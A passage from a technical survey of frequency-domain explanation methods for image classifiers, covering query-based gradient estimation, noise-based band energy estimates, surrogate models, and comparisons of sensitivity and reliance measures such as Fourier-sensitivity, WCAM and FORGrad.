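They offer two ways to set the noise level. One chooses the level whose filter best matches the network's spectrum, and the other, SpectralLens, averages maps over many levels. Both make the procedure more consistent, but neither shows that the chosen range is the one that matters for the decision.

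The effect on spatial frequencies is indirect but probably real, because Mehrpanah and colleagues found that fine image detail tends to coincide with fast variation in the score. Stronger smoothing may therefore make a network look more dependent on coarse shapes. Repeating a smoothed WAM map at three or four noise levels would show whether this happens, and would take perhaps a hundred backward passes per image.

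## Estimating those gradients from queries

Backpropagation requires access to the inside of the network, but the gradient it computes depends only on the scores. If U is a wave of length one, the gradient's component along U is

$$\langle \nabla f(x),\, U\rangle = \lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x+hU)-f(x-hU)}{2h}$$

and a query can return each score on the right. Two networks that give the same scores for every image therefore have the same gradient at every image where a gradient exists, however different their layers are. The two programs in the first section, one weighting pixels and the other weighting Fourier coefficients, are an example. White-box access makes the gradient cheap and exact, but someone without it can still find the gradient, at a price.

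Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this property into a requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, an attribution method must explain them identically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that an attribution that violates this requirement may carry information about the network's architecture. Gradients satisfy the requirement, as does anything computed only from gradients and the image, including Fourier-sensitivity and all three versions of WAM. Kasmi and colleagues discuss the axiom for the path-integrated version. Putting the same inverse wavelet transform in front of two equivalent networks leaves them equivalent.

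Methods that read the layers can break the rule. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a method that looks for interactions between inputs in a network's first layer, although two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers. A frequency analysis of first-layer filters has the same problem, and GradCAM, which uses a late layer, is also out of reach of queries. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation fail too, because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, and the chain rule doesn't hold for those. (The inequality they print as the reason is actually an equality, since its terms cancel. The failure needs several intermediate values, among which the method has to divide the credit.)

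The condition that a gradient exists matters at kinks, such as the one in max(0, x) at x = 0, where common software sets the slope to 0. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0. Querying the function once on each side of 0 gives the correct slope. Photographs rarely land exactly on a kink, so this seldom matters in practice.

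### Which score the gradient belongs to

"The same outputs" must refer to the outputs the experimenter can see. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g. If g is 100 times the strength of some fine wave, each logit appears extremely sensitive to that wave, although this added sensitivity has no effect on the classification. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real network, changing its logit-based attributions without changing its probabilities.

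Someone who receives only probabilities therefore can't recover the gradient of a single logit, no matter how many queries they send. The part they can't recover doesn't affect the model's answer. They can still estimate the gradient of log(p_a/p_b), the difference between two logits, which g doesn't change and which doesn't flatten out when the model is confident. This difference seems the better choice even with white-box access. The same applies to removal scores that use one logit, such as Occluded Frequency.

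### One wave at a time

In practice the step h can't shrink to zero, so the experimenter adds the wave at a small strength h, subtracts it at the same strength, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. For the linear score on the toy row, a step of 0.1 along the fast wave gives scores 0.3 above and 0.3 below the original, so the estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which is the exact slope.

A version that needs fewer queries compares one altered image with the original. *MAFT* (2024), which uses this version to test black-box models for unfair decisions, shows that the estimate's error is proportional to the step. For the function x₁² + x₂² at the point (2, 3), a step of 0.001 gives slopes of 4.001 and 6.001 instead of 4 and 6. The two-sided version gives exactly 4 and 6, and for smooth functions in general its error shrinks with the square of the step.

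A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 independent directions, counting two phases for most frequencies and three colour channels. The two-sided estimate of the whole gradient takes 301,056 queries, or more than eight hours at ten queries a second, whereas backpropagation needs one backward pass. Fourier-sensitivity averages the colour channels before it transforms the gradient, so it needs only grey waves, but these still require 100,352 queries per image. At the same rate, the 1,000 images that Krishnamachari and colleagues used would take 116 days.

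Measuring only the lowest eighth of the frequency range, horizontally and vertically, reduces the number of queries to 4,704, two for each of 2,352 colour waves. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted black-box searches for misleading images to low frequencies and needed 2 to 4 times fewer queries. This reduction is much smaller than the 64-fold reduction in directions, probably because a search only has to find one change that works, whereas an explanation has to measure every direction. Their result doesn't show which frequencies a classifier uses on ordinary photographs.

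### Rounded scores and the size of the step

Suppose a model returns scores rounded to two decimal places, and the true score rises by 0.02 per unit of length along some wave. The original image has a true score of 0.8731. With a step of 0.1, the two altered images have true scores of 0.8751 and 0.8711, which the model returns as 0.88 and 0.87, so the estimated slope is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the original score had been 0.8721, both returned scores would have been 0.87 and the estimate would have been zero. At this step size, the estimate is always a multiple of 0.05, so it can't equal the true slope of 0.02.

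Rounding to units of δ can change the difference between two scores by up to δ, and therefore the slope by up to δ/2h. To keep that error below a tenth of the slope s, the step must satisfy

$$h \geq \frac{5\,\delta}{s}$$

which is 2.5 in this example. Added to a grey 224-pixel image, such a wave changes a typical pixel by about 1% of the brightness range, which is tolerable. For a wave with a slope of 0.002, the minimum is 25, well above the length of 15.7 at which Yin and colleagues found waves that ruined most of a network's answers. A difference over a step that long no longer says much about the gradient. With four decimal places, the minimum falls to 0.25.

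The image file format also limits how small a wave can be. Files usually store 256 levels of brightness, and on a 224×224-pixel image, a wave with a Euclidean norm below about 0.3 never reaches half a level, so saving the file removes it completely. Somewhat larger waves survive as coarse steps, which also contain other frequencies. The experimenter should therefore calculate slopes from the saved images, not from the intended waves.

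Long steps also cross kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The earlier score term 3 × max(0, h − 0.9), where h is the strength of the toy row's fast wave, has a slope of 3 at h = 1. A two-sided step of 0.5 subtracts the term's value at h = 0.5, which is 0, from its value at h = 1.5, which is 1.8, and divides by the distance of 1 to give 1.8. This is the correct average slope between those points, which is sometimes more useful than the slope at a single point, but backpropagation would return 3.

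### The energy of a whole band

Most frequency explanations report bands, and estimating a band's total takes far fewer queries than estimating each of its coefficients separately. The following is a calculation, not an experiment on a network.

Let $g_k$ be the gradient's component along wave $U_k$, with all the waves perpendicular and of length one. The energy of the gradient in band B, which Fourier-sensitivity turns into a share, is $G_B = \sum_{k\in B} g_k^2$. The experimenter draws an independent Gaussian number $\xi_k$ with mean 0 and variance 1 for every wave in the band and adds the waves up in those proportions to get the noise pattern $v = \sum_{k\in B}\xi_k U_k$. The slope of the score along v is $s = \sum_{k\in B}\xi_k g_k$. Squaring it produces terms in $\xi_k^2$, which average 1, and products of different ξ's, which average 0. So

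$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sum_{k\in B} g_k^2 = G_B$$

The toy row's slow band has two waves, a quarter of a cycle apart. The linear score's gradient has components 0.8 and 0.6 along them, so the band's energy is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Suppose three draws of the two random numbers are (1.2, −0.5), (0.3, 1.6) and (−0.9, −0.7). The slopes are then 0.66, 1.2 and −1.14, and their squares average 1.06. An estimate from only three draws would usually be less accurate than this.

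Because s is a sum of Gaussian numbers, it is Gaussian too, and its square has a variance of $2G_B^2$. The average over m noise patterns then has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{2/m}$$

With 200 patterns, that is 10%. Each pattern takes two queries, so ten bands take 4,000 queries, or about seven minutes at ten queries a second. The full gradient requires 75 times as many. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, so a 1,000-pixel image needs no more queries than a 32-pixel one.

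Statisticians have long used random directions in this way. Srinivas and Fleuret use a closely related method, Hutchinson's estimator, to approximate the sum of a logit's second derivatives. They compare scores with and without random noise, which requires no backward pass.

Profiling a whole model takes even fewer queries per image, because the errors average out across images. One noise pattern per band for each of 1,000 images takes 20,000 queries. The standard error would be about 4.5% if every image had the same gradient energy, and it rises as images differ. This profile adds up energies across images, so it gives more weight to images with large gradients than Fourier-sensitivity does, which averages each image's shares. Averaging shares would take more queries, because one pattern per band is too few to estimate a single image's shares.

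Random noise saves queries but doesn't solve the rounding problem. In a band of 10,000 waves, a random change of length one typically moves the score by a hundredth of the gradient's length in that band. If the gradient's length there is 0.2, the slope is 0.002, and scores with two decimal places again require a change of length 25.

### Whole maps from random noise

Noise can also produce a full map of the gradient. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add Gaussian noise $z_i$ of standard deviation σ to every pixel, multiply each noise pattern by the score it produced, and average:

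$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

Patterns that raise the score get more weight than patterns that lower it, so the average tends to point in the direction of the gradient. The expected value of this average is provably the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image, which is what SmoothGrad computes with white-box access.

They then compared the estimates with backpropagated gradients by cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for unrelated ones. The similarity was 7.8% with 1,000 noisy copies, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000. Even for a perfectly linear score, the expected similarity with n copies of an image with d values is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, or 25% and 63% for the two larger counts. Some of the remaining shortfall probably comes from multiplying the noise by the whole score instead of by the change in the score.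 Computing the change would take one extra query, to get the original image's score. Limiting the noise to small random blocks of the image, a tenth of its size, raised the similarity to 38.5%.

These maps nevertheless did slightly better than exact gradients in deletion and insertion tests. With integrated gradients on ResNet-18, for example, the estimated version scored 64.8 on insertion against 62.2 for the exact version, and 10.3 against 11.9 on deletion, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing by the noise. That may be right, but then a good score in these tests is no evidence that a method has recovered the gradient. A frequency profile needs the gradient itself, including the fine detail that smoothing removes.

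Their method can also work without scores. When a model returns only a label, they use the distance between that label and the correct one in WordNet, a database of related words. They also applied the method to GPT-Vision, an early OpenAI model that answers in prose, using a second model to measure how similar its reply was to the correct text. The resulting gradient is the gradient of that similarity score, so it partly reflects the second model.

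Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradients per image, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and finding just 20 of them wave by wave would take six million queries. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, avoid this with a method called GEEX, which uses 5,000. Every query picks a random point on the line between a baseline image $x_0$ and the real one, and adds fresh noise ε there:

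$$\xi = \frac{x-x_0}{n}\odot\sum f\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)+\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

The gradient estimate at each point on the line is inaccurate, but neighbouring points have similar gradients, so their errors partly cancel. The noise comes in pairs of opposite sign, which reduces the error further. Cai and Wunder prove implementation invariance by noting that two equivalent networks return the same scores for the same queries, and so produce the same map.

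The evaluation used a deletion test that measures the average relative drop in the score, so a larger drop is better. RISE, an earlier query-only method that averages random masks, used the same number of queries.

| Network | Deleted pixels become | Integrated gradients (exact) | GEEX | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | black | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.309 |
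| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | black | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.357 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | blurred | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.400 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | random noise | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.743 |

GEEX did as well as the exact method on images 28 pixels wide but worse on images 299 pixels wide. The gap on the larger images was small or large depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, and it narrowed as Cai and Wunder allowed more queries.

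They also wrongly claim that the estimate converges to the actual gradient whatever the noise level. For f(x) = x³, it converges to 3x² + 3σ² instead of 3x². In general, it converges to the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies. GEEX's attributions therefore add up to the difference between two smoothed scores. The smoothing was heavy, with σ set to 1.0 for the small images and 0.3 for ImageNet.

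For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder blur the noise with a small Gaussian filter, five pixels wide with a standard deviation of 0.7, to reduce random error. At the highest horizontal frequency, the filter leaves about 18% of the amplitude it leaves at the lowest. The estimated gradient shrinks by at least as much there, so its Fourier transform would show a preference for low frequencies created by the filter. Noise with known strength in each frequency band avoids this problem, because the experimenter can divide that strength out.

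Later work has extended the approach. In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) estimate gradients in a "proxy space" instead of directly on the input, so the method works for any type of data, and they report that the results are unbiased estimates of Shapley values. The strengths of 12 frequency bands look like a natural proxy space for images, and with so few dimensions the random error should be much smaller than in pixel maps. In *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, Kim et al. (2025) use a derivative-free gradient for attribution and to generate counterfactuals, which are altered images that the classifier would label differently.

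### Reading the gradients of a substitute

An experimenter can train a second network to imitate the first one's outputs and then backpropagate through the copy, instead of estimating gradients image by image. Once the copy is trained, explanations require no further queries. But a copy learns much less from an output than from a gradient. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how explanations can leak information about models, cites an experiment on a small digit classifier in which training a copy to 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 labels. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. An owner who wants to keep a model private therefore has reason to withhold gradients even while selling scores.

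A copy that gives the right answers can still have the wrong gradients because, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, two losses can stay close while their gradients differ greatly. For example, if the copy's score equals the original's plus 0.01 × sin(1000c), where c is the strength of some wave, the scores never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes along that wave can differ by as much as 10.

Labels constrain the copy even less. The error rates of Yin and colleagues' standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks imply that the two agree on at least 83% of the images, yet their heat maps are very different at high frequencies. If one were a copy of the other, it would match most of the original's labels but give a badly misleading frequency profile.

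A copy is also most likely to go wrong at high frequencies. Suppose the fast wave's strength stays between −1 and 1 in all the training images, and the original's slope along it is 3. A copy that ignores this wave is off by at most 3 points, and the label stays the same whenever the winning class leads by more than that. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so they provide little information about the slope there. Training the copy on scores instead of labels helps, as does including images with noise in each band. Krishnamachari and colleagues mention Sobolev training, in which the copy also learns to match the original's gradients. Without white-box access, the copy could instead learn to match slopes measured along random waves.

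An experimenter can test a copy before relying on it by drawing random noise patterns from one frequency band, measuring the original's slope along each with two queries, and calculating the copy's slopes from its gradient. For Gaussian noise, the correlation between the two sets of slopes estimates the cosine similarity of the two gradients within that band. With 200 patterns, or 400 queries per band, its standard error is at most about 0.07. Each band needs a separate test, because close agreement at low frequencies could otherwise hide errors in the copy's gradient at all the high ones.

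## What happens when both kinds of method examine the same model

Suppose a classifier's score depends on only two waves. In one image, the low-frequency wave has an amplitude of 100 and the high-frequency wave has an amplitude of 1. The score is 0.1 times the first amplitude plus the second, or 11. The gradient is 0.1 along the low-frequency wave and 1 along the high-frequency wave. Squaring these gives 0.01 and 1, so about 99% of the gradient's power is at the high frequency. But deleting the low-frequency wave lowers the score by 10, while deleting the high-frequency wave lowers it by only 1.

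Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the model is to each wave, while deletion measures how much the model relies on it. Either kind of access is enough to get both results here. Someone who can only query the model can find the two slopes by adding a little of each wave, and someone with the gradient can multiply each slope by its wave's amplitude and get 10 and 1 without deleting anything.

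Published measures often square the values, which widens the gap. If random masks dim both waves, as in WCAM, the low frequency accounts for 10²/(10² + 1²), or 99%, of the variance in the score. For the same model and image, Fourier-sensitivity would assign 99% to the high frequency, while WCAM would assign 99% to the low one.

If the score is linear and amplitudes in photographs fall roughly as 1/f, removing a wave lowers the score in proportion to the wave's slope divided by f. When slopes fall with frequency, low frequencies rank first by both sensitivity (the slope) and reliance (the drop in score). When slopes rise, the two rankings are opposite unless the slopes rise faster than f. For example, if the slope quadruples between 4 and 64 cycles per image while the amplitude falls to a sixteenth, the wave at 64 cycles counts four times as much as the wave at 4 by sensitivity, but a quarter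 as much by reliance.

### Networks with a built-in preference

Nobody knows in advance which frequencies an ordinary network uses, so agreement between two methods could mean that both are wrong in the same way. Krishnamachari and colleagues got around this by training networks to favour chosen frequencies. To the usual training loss they added a penalty on the share of gradient power outside the chosen range. For a network meant to favour low frequencies, the total loss is

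$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $P_k$ is the share of gradient power in ring k, N is the image's width in pixels and λ is the penalty's strength, usually 0.5. Similar penalties produced networks that favour the middle range (N/6 to N/3) or the high range (above N/3), and a fourth penalty spread the sensitivity evenly. Training on filtered images would be simpler but works badly. A network trained only on the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 scored 15.3% on ordinary test images, while the one trained with the high-frequency penalty scored 93.5%.

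The penalty uses the same quantity as Fourier-sensitivity, so finding the intended profile after training shows only that the training worked. Two tests that only query the model provide the independent evidence.

In the first test, the researchers added single waves of norm 4 to the images and counted errors, as in a Fourier heat map. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the low-frequency network made the most errors under low-frequency waves, the middle-frequency network made the most under middle-frequency waves, and the evenly spread network made errors across the spectrum. The standard networks made most of their errors at middle and high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low and middle frequencies on SVHN. The errors matched the gradient profiles in all eight cases, but this comes from comparing charts rather than measuring correlations. The test didn't include the high-frequency network.

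The heat maps also show overall differences in sensitivity, which the gradient profiles leave out. Averaged over all the added waves, accuracy on SVHN was 91.0% for the low-frequency network and 70.9% for the middle-frequency one. (Part of the difference comes from the grid of frequencies, since the low range makes up only about 9% of it.)

The second test removed every frequency beyond a given radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, radius 5 keeps about 8% of the coefficients.

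| Training, CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Low-frequency | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Middle-frequency | 90.6% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 46.2% |
| High-frequency | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| Evenly spread | 87.9% | 85.0% | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

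At radius 5, the order of the networks mostly follows their gradient profiles. The low-frequency network lost 9 points of accuracy, while the standard network fell most of the way to the 10% expected from guessing.

The high-frequency network was most sensitive to fine detail but did not rely on it much, much like the linear model above. Its favoured range starts just below radius 11, so filtering at that radius removed almost all of it, yet the network still classified 76.4% of the images correctly. The effect is clearer on larger images. On 25 ImageNet classes, the favoured range starts at about radius 75. Removing everything beyond radius 37 lowered the high-frequency network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 78.2%, not much more than the standard network's fall from 84.6% to 77.2%.

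The same filtering lowered the middle-frequency network's score by 12.2 points, more than any other network's. This makes sense because its favoured range runs from about radius 37 to 75.

Adversarial training concentrates the gradient at low frequencies, but on these larger images it barely changed the score at radius 20 (54.3%, against 54.2% for the standard network). A low-frequency gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can classify blurred images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 5, the adversarially trained network scored much higher than the standard one, 67.5% against 18.6%.

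Krishnamachari and colleagues also cut CIFAR-10 images into squares and shuffled them, which breaks up large shapes but keeps local detail. With four squares, accuracy was 66.5% for the standard network, 60.7% for the high-frequency one and 43.2% for the low-frequency one. The sharp seams between shuffled squares should mainly disturb networks sensitive to high frequencies, but those networks did best, which supports the idea that the others depended more on overall shape. However, the middle-frequency and evenly spread networks both scored 46.8%, so the test can't distinguish a preference for low frequencies from a broader one.

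These are good tests of sensitivity measures because the researchers built in a known sensitivity, but they are weaker tests of methods that measure reliance, such as WCAM. A better test of those methods would train the network on images in which only one frequency band distinguishes the classes, so that the network has to rely on that band. The artificial signals used to test FreqRISE work this way.

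The strength of the penalty, λ, can also be varied. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 gradually moved the gradient profile towards low frequencies, while accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.8% to 87.1%. Checking whether the heat maps and the filtering results shift by similar amounts as λ increases would be a more demanding test than comparing a few extreme networks.

### WCAM's benchmark scores

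*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) compared WCAM with methods of both kinds on 100 ImageNet images and four networks. Its main measure was μ-fidelity, the test with random sets of features that also appears in WAM's benchmark. The table gives the most informative rows. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, and Sobol is the pixel method whose procedure WCAM adopted.

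| Method | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| VarGrad | gradients | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.279 | 0.093 |
| RISE | queries | 0.020 | 0.074 | −0.025 | 0.042 |
| Sobol | queries | 0.095 | 0.108 | −0.036 | 0.013 |
| WCAM | queries | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| WCAM, summed over scales | queries | 0.016 | −0.037 | 0.020 | −0.016 |

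WCAM has the highest score on three of the four networks. The last row gives the scores when the importance at each location is added up over all scales, which turns the wavelet map into an ordinary pixel map. These scores are close to zero, and the advantage disappears. Kasmi and colleagues describe this version as similar to other methods, but it has the lowest score on three networks.

They attribute WCAM's lead to its ability to show that coarse scales are essential. That is plausible, but the importance of coarse scales also makes the test easier. Most of a photograph's energy is in a few coarse cells, so whether a random set includes them largely determines how far the probability falls. Any map that scores those cells highly will correlate well with the drops, even if it gets the fine scales wrong.

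Insertion tests favour WCAM's wavelet maps, as they did WAM's. With a two-level transform, WCAM's 49 coarsest cells, about 6% of the total, give the network a 56-pixel version of the whole photograph. The results vary widely between networks. On EfficientNet, WCAM's insertion score was 0.737, far above the next best at 0.402, but on VGG16 it was 0.150, higher than only one other method. Perhaps some networks classify partly rebuilt wavelet images much better than others do, in which case the score partly measures that ability.

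The fairest comparison in the study is between Sobol and the version of WCAM summed over scales, because both produce pixel maps by nearly the same procedure. Their insertion scores were similar (0.428 and 0.440 on ResNet-50, for example). Sobol had better deletion scores, where lower is better, on all four networks, with 0.144 against 0.221 on ResNet-50. The wavelet transform therefore doesn't seem to locate important regions any better, but it adds information about scale, which pixel tests can't evaluate.

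To compare a gradient method with WCAM directly, one could multiply the wavelet gradients by the image's coefficients, sum the products within the same 784 cells, and remove cells from both maps in the same way.

### Adversarially trained models and coarse scales

According to both WCAM and WAM, the gradient-based method that Kasmi and colleagues developed later, adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse scales than standard ones do. The WCAM study found the same for networks trained with several kinds of data augmentation. The scales had the same order of importance in all the networks, but importance was spread less evenly across scales in the robust ones.

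This agreement is useful confirmation because one method uses only scores and the other only gradients. But methods probably agree most easily on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity at high frequencies, where photographs already have little energy, so measures of sensitivity and reliance both shift towards coarse scales. Methods are more likely to disagree on standard networks, whose sensitivity often rises with frequency.

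### High-frequency noise in gradients

Several query methods do better than most gradient methods on standard benchmarks for pixel maps, which is surprising because gradients contain far more information than scores. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the difference to high-frequency noise in the gradient. They compared the spectra of the maps, averaged over 1,000 images, and found much more high-frequency power in those from gradient methods.

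One source of the noise is max-pooling, which halves the resolution by keeping only the largest value in each group of neighbours. For example, if the pixels (9, 7, 4, 3) are pooled in pairs and the score is the sum of the two maxima, the score is 9 + 4 = 13. Small changes to the second and fourth pixels don't affect the score, so the gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0). This is half the flat pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) plus half the fast pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), so half of the gradient's power is at the highest frequency. If the score used each pair's average instead, the gradient would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has no high-frequency part.

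In real networks, the high-frequency power jumped at each step that reduced the resolution. Muzellec and colleagues found nearly the same layer-by-layer pattern in an untrained ResNet-50, so training can't be the main cause. Replacing the max-pooling and strided layers with average-pooling greatly reduced the high-frequency power, although some remained. In VGG16, max-pooling added less noise when it moved one position at a time, which preserved the resolution.

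Their remedy, FORGrad, removes gradient frequencies above a cut-off before computing the map. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method by maximising faithfulness (insertion minus deletion) on 1,280 images, then tested on 1,280 others. These are the results for ResNet-50. HSIC is another query method, based on the statistical dependence between masks and scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | With FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images, unfiltered |
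|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
| SquareGrad (squared gradients, averaged) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 |
| Occlusion (queries) | 0.20 | – | 368 |
| HSIC (queries) | 0.33 | – | 456 |
| Sobol (queries) | 0.34 | – | 578 |
| RISE (queries) | 0.41 | – | 626 |

Filtering helped the plain gradient and SmoothGrad most, and it took almost no extra time. The two kinds of method overlapped in score even without filtering. VarGrad and SquareGrad were already ahead of Sobol and HSIC and gained nothing from filtering, while occlusion, the simplest query method, scored about as low as the plain gradient.

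Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the query methods may also do well because they resemble the tests. Occlusion covers parts of an image and records the drop in the model's score, and the deletion test does nearly the same. The results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When the researchers used random noise instead of zero, FORGrad still raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.18 to 0.21, but no longer brought it level with the query methods. The last three methods in the table scored between 0.33 and 0.36.

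On other architectures, the gains were smaller or less consistent. For a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the plain gradient's faithfulness from 0.09 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. The procedure could have chosen not to filter, so the cut-off it chose evidently didn't generalize to new images.

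The same study found that μ-fidelity is biased toward scattered maps over smooth ones. Meaningless maps made by scattering pixels at random scored 0.31, not far below the plain gradient's 0.39, while meaningless maps with one smooth blob scored 0.14. WCAM's pixel version may therefore score low partly because it is smooth. Comparing μ-fidelity scores between papers is also unsafe, since the WCAM study reports 0.108 for Sobol and the FORGrad study reports 0.47, both on versions of ResNet-50.

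### What the noise does to frequency profiles

If pooling adds high frequencies to every gradient, a profile computed from gradients may partly describe the network's architecture rather than what it learned. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that these frequencies carry no useful information. They used the gradient to predict how the score would react to small changes in the image, and removing the gradient's high frequencies barely increased the prediction error. This result depends on which changes they tried, because a change with little high-frequency content can't test whether the gradient's high frequencies are useful.

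"Noise" also seems too strong a word when the goal is to measure sensitivity. Adding the fast pattern at strength 0.1 raises the max-pooling score by 0.2. An attacker who follows the gradient of a standard CIFAR-10 network produces largely high-frequency changes, and these changes mislead the network.

However, this sensitivity can fade quickly as the change gets larger. Adding the fast pattern at strength 2 to (9, 7, 4, 3) gives (11, 5, 6, 1), which scores 17. Subtracting it gives (7, 9, 2, 5), which scores 14. The average slope is therefore 0.75, compared with 2 for very small changes, because the subtraction makes the other pixel in each pair the larger one. For the flat pattern, the slope is 2 at both strengths. Heat maps use strong waves, so a gradient profile can give more weight to high frequencies than a heat map does. The agreement on CIFAR-10 and SVHN suggests that this effect doesn't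 dominate the profiles of those networks.

The noise matters most in comparisons between architectures. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, computed gradient-based heatmaps of important pixels for over 150 models, took the spectrum of each map, and averaged its frequencies weighted by energy:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{\omega} \omega\, \bar{E}(\omega)$$

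where $\bar{E}(\omega)$ is the share of the map's energy at frequency ω. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower averages, and transformers had slightly lower ones than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features.

Pooling could also explain at least part of this. Transformers lack max-pooling, so their gradients should contain less of this noise whatever they have learned. If more accurate convolutional networks also tend to use less max-pooling, that could contribute to the overall trend. Computing the average for an untrained copy of each model would give a baseline. The contrast between standard and adversarially trained ResNets is more reliable because comparing networks of the same architecture avoids most of the problem.

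The spectrum of a heatmap can also differ completely from the frequencies a model responds to. A model that responds only to the fast pattern has the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1), but heatmaps of plain gradients usually show absolute values, here (1, 1, 1, 1), which have no high-frequency content. Fourier-sensitivity keeps the signs, which avoids this error. This difference may be one reason why Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Garity and colleagues place transformers at lower frequencies than convolutional networks.

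Garity and colleagues also tested their models with queries alone. They combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and checked whether the model gave the label of the image that supplied the phases. More accurate models gave that label more often, although even the best reached only about half of human performance. This supports the claim that better models use phase more, but not the further claim that they use low-frequency phase, because the test swaps phases at every frequency. Swapping phases in one frequency band at a time would test the second claim. With 12 bands and the same 5,000 images, this would take 60,000 queries per model.

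### The methods side by side

The computation figures below come from the published designs or the examples worked out earlier. A forward and backward pass together take about as much computation as three queries.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per image | Measures | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | labels | 514 queries (CIFAR-10), 1,985 (ImageNet) | sensitivity | dataset |
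| Critical-band masking | labels | 1 query, about 1,100 images | sensitivity | dataset |
| Smallest wave that changes the answer | labels | 169 queries for 12 bands | sensitivity | single image |
| Filtering by radius | labels | 1 query per radius | reliance | dataset |
| Phase swapping | labels | 1 query | reliance on phase | dataset |
| Occluded Frequency | one score | 64 queries (32 × 32 pixels) | reliance | single image or class |
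| Frequency shortcuts | one score | 25,090 queries (224 × 224 pixels) | reliance | class |
| Shapley values | one score | 1,102 queries for 12 bands | reliance | single image |
| WCAM | one score | 6,288 queries | reliance | single image |
| Gradient energy from random noise | precise scores | 4,000 queries for 10 bands | sensitivity | single image or dataset |
| Fourier-sensitivity | gradients | 1 backward pass | sensitivity | dataset |
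| WAM, smoothed | gradients | 1 backward pass per noisy copy, perhaps 25 | sensitivity | single image |
| WAM, path-integrated | gradients | 1 backward pass per step, typically 20 to 300 | closer to reliance | single image |
| Optimised wavelet mask | gradients | about 500 backward passes | reliance | single image |

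## What only weights and activations show

None of the methods in that table identifies the layers or units that process a given frequency. The first section explained why with two linear programs, and the same argument applies to whole neural networks.

### Two networks with the same answers

Let network A be any classifier that reads pixels. Network B is A with some extra layers in front. The first of these computes the image's Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient a then goes to a pair of rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. One unit of the pair receives a and the other −a, and B subtracts the second output from the first. This restores the coefficient, because

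$$\text{relu}(a) - \text{relu}(-a) = a$$

B then transforms the coefficients back into pixels and runs A on them.

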